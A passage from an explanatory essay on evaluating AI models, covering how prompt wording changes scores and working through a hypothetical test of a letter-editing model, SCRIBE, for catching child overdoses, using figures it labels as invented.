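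Neither conclusion follows from the answers alone. To choose between the two conclusions, someone would have to separately test what the models know about the films, or give the models the facts they need and see whether their recommendations improve.

Even simple accuracy depended on how the instructions were worded, a choice that evaluators seldom report. When the researchers averaged over 20 wordings of each instruction instead of using only the original, some scores moved by as much as 15 percentage points. On a task about causes, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording, but lower when the scores were averaged over many wordings. An evaluator should therefore report a ranking only if it holds under reasonable changes in wording and method, or explain why one choice suits the purpose better.

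### A worked verdict

A hypothetical children's hospital is considering a model called SCRIBE to edit its letters. The hospital hopes that SCRIBE will also notice when a letter contains a dose of medicine that is too high for the child's weight. In the argument-based account, the intended inference is that SCRIBE can serve as a safeguard against overdoses in letters. The figures below are invented. The last column gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result.

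| Test (invented figures) | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar cases, on request** | | | |
| Published exam questions | 196 of 200 correct | 98% | 95–99% |
| **New cases, on request** | | | |
| New numbers | 97 of 100 correct | 97% | 92–99% |
| New wording | 95 of 100 correct | 95% | 89–98% |
| Weight in pounds | 91 of 100 correct | 91% | 84–95% |
| Daily limit split over several doses | 58 of 100 correct | 58% | 48–67% |
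| **Unprompted use, while editing letters** | | | |
| Letters with an overdose | 126 of 300 flagged | 42% | 37–48% |
| Letters with safe doses | 9 of 300 flagged | 3% | 2–6% |

SCRIBE's developer could combine the first five rows and advertise an accuracy of 90%, but that would hide the most useful information in the table. The exam questions are weak evidence because they may have been in SCRIBE's training data. The new cases are better evidence, and they show that SCRIBE handles three of the four changes well. It does badly when it must divide a daily limit among several doses. Its 58% accuracy on those questions is not far above guessing if half of them contain an overdose.

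The letters in the last two rows contain only the three kinds of dose that SCRIBE handles well when asked, with an average accuracy of 94%. It still misses more than half of the overdoses in these letters, so difficulty with the calculation can't explain most of these failures.

The evaluators then repeat the test, this time inviting SCRIBE to mention any concerns, without referring to doses. SCRIBE now flags 240 of the 300 letters with an overdose (80%) and 12 of the 300 safe ones (4%). Its *d*′, which measures how well it tells the two kinds of letter apart, rises from about 1.7 to about 2.6. Greater willingness to speak up would not explain this rise. More likely, SCRIBE had not been checking the doses in many of the letters in the first test.

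The evidence supports this claim:

> When asked, SCRIBE can usually tell whether a dose is too high for a child's weight, including in questions with new numbers, new wording or weights in pounds (about 94% correct). It is unreliable when a daily limit is split over several doses. While editing letters without a reminder, it flags about 42% of overdoses of the kinds it can recognise when asked, and about 3% of safe letters.

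Saying simply that SCRIBE can or can't check doses would mislead the hospital. A claim based on the test applies only to the version, prompts and software tested, so the hospital should repeat the test if any of them changes.

Adding the invitation to every request would be a sensible improvement, and the hospital could then say that the model and the invitation together catch about 80% of these overdoses. A pharmacist should still check every letter, because about one in five of these overdoses would get through. Even direct questions would not make SCRIBE safe to rely on alone, since at 94% accuracy it would get eight doses in a row right only about 61% of the time.
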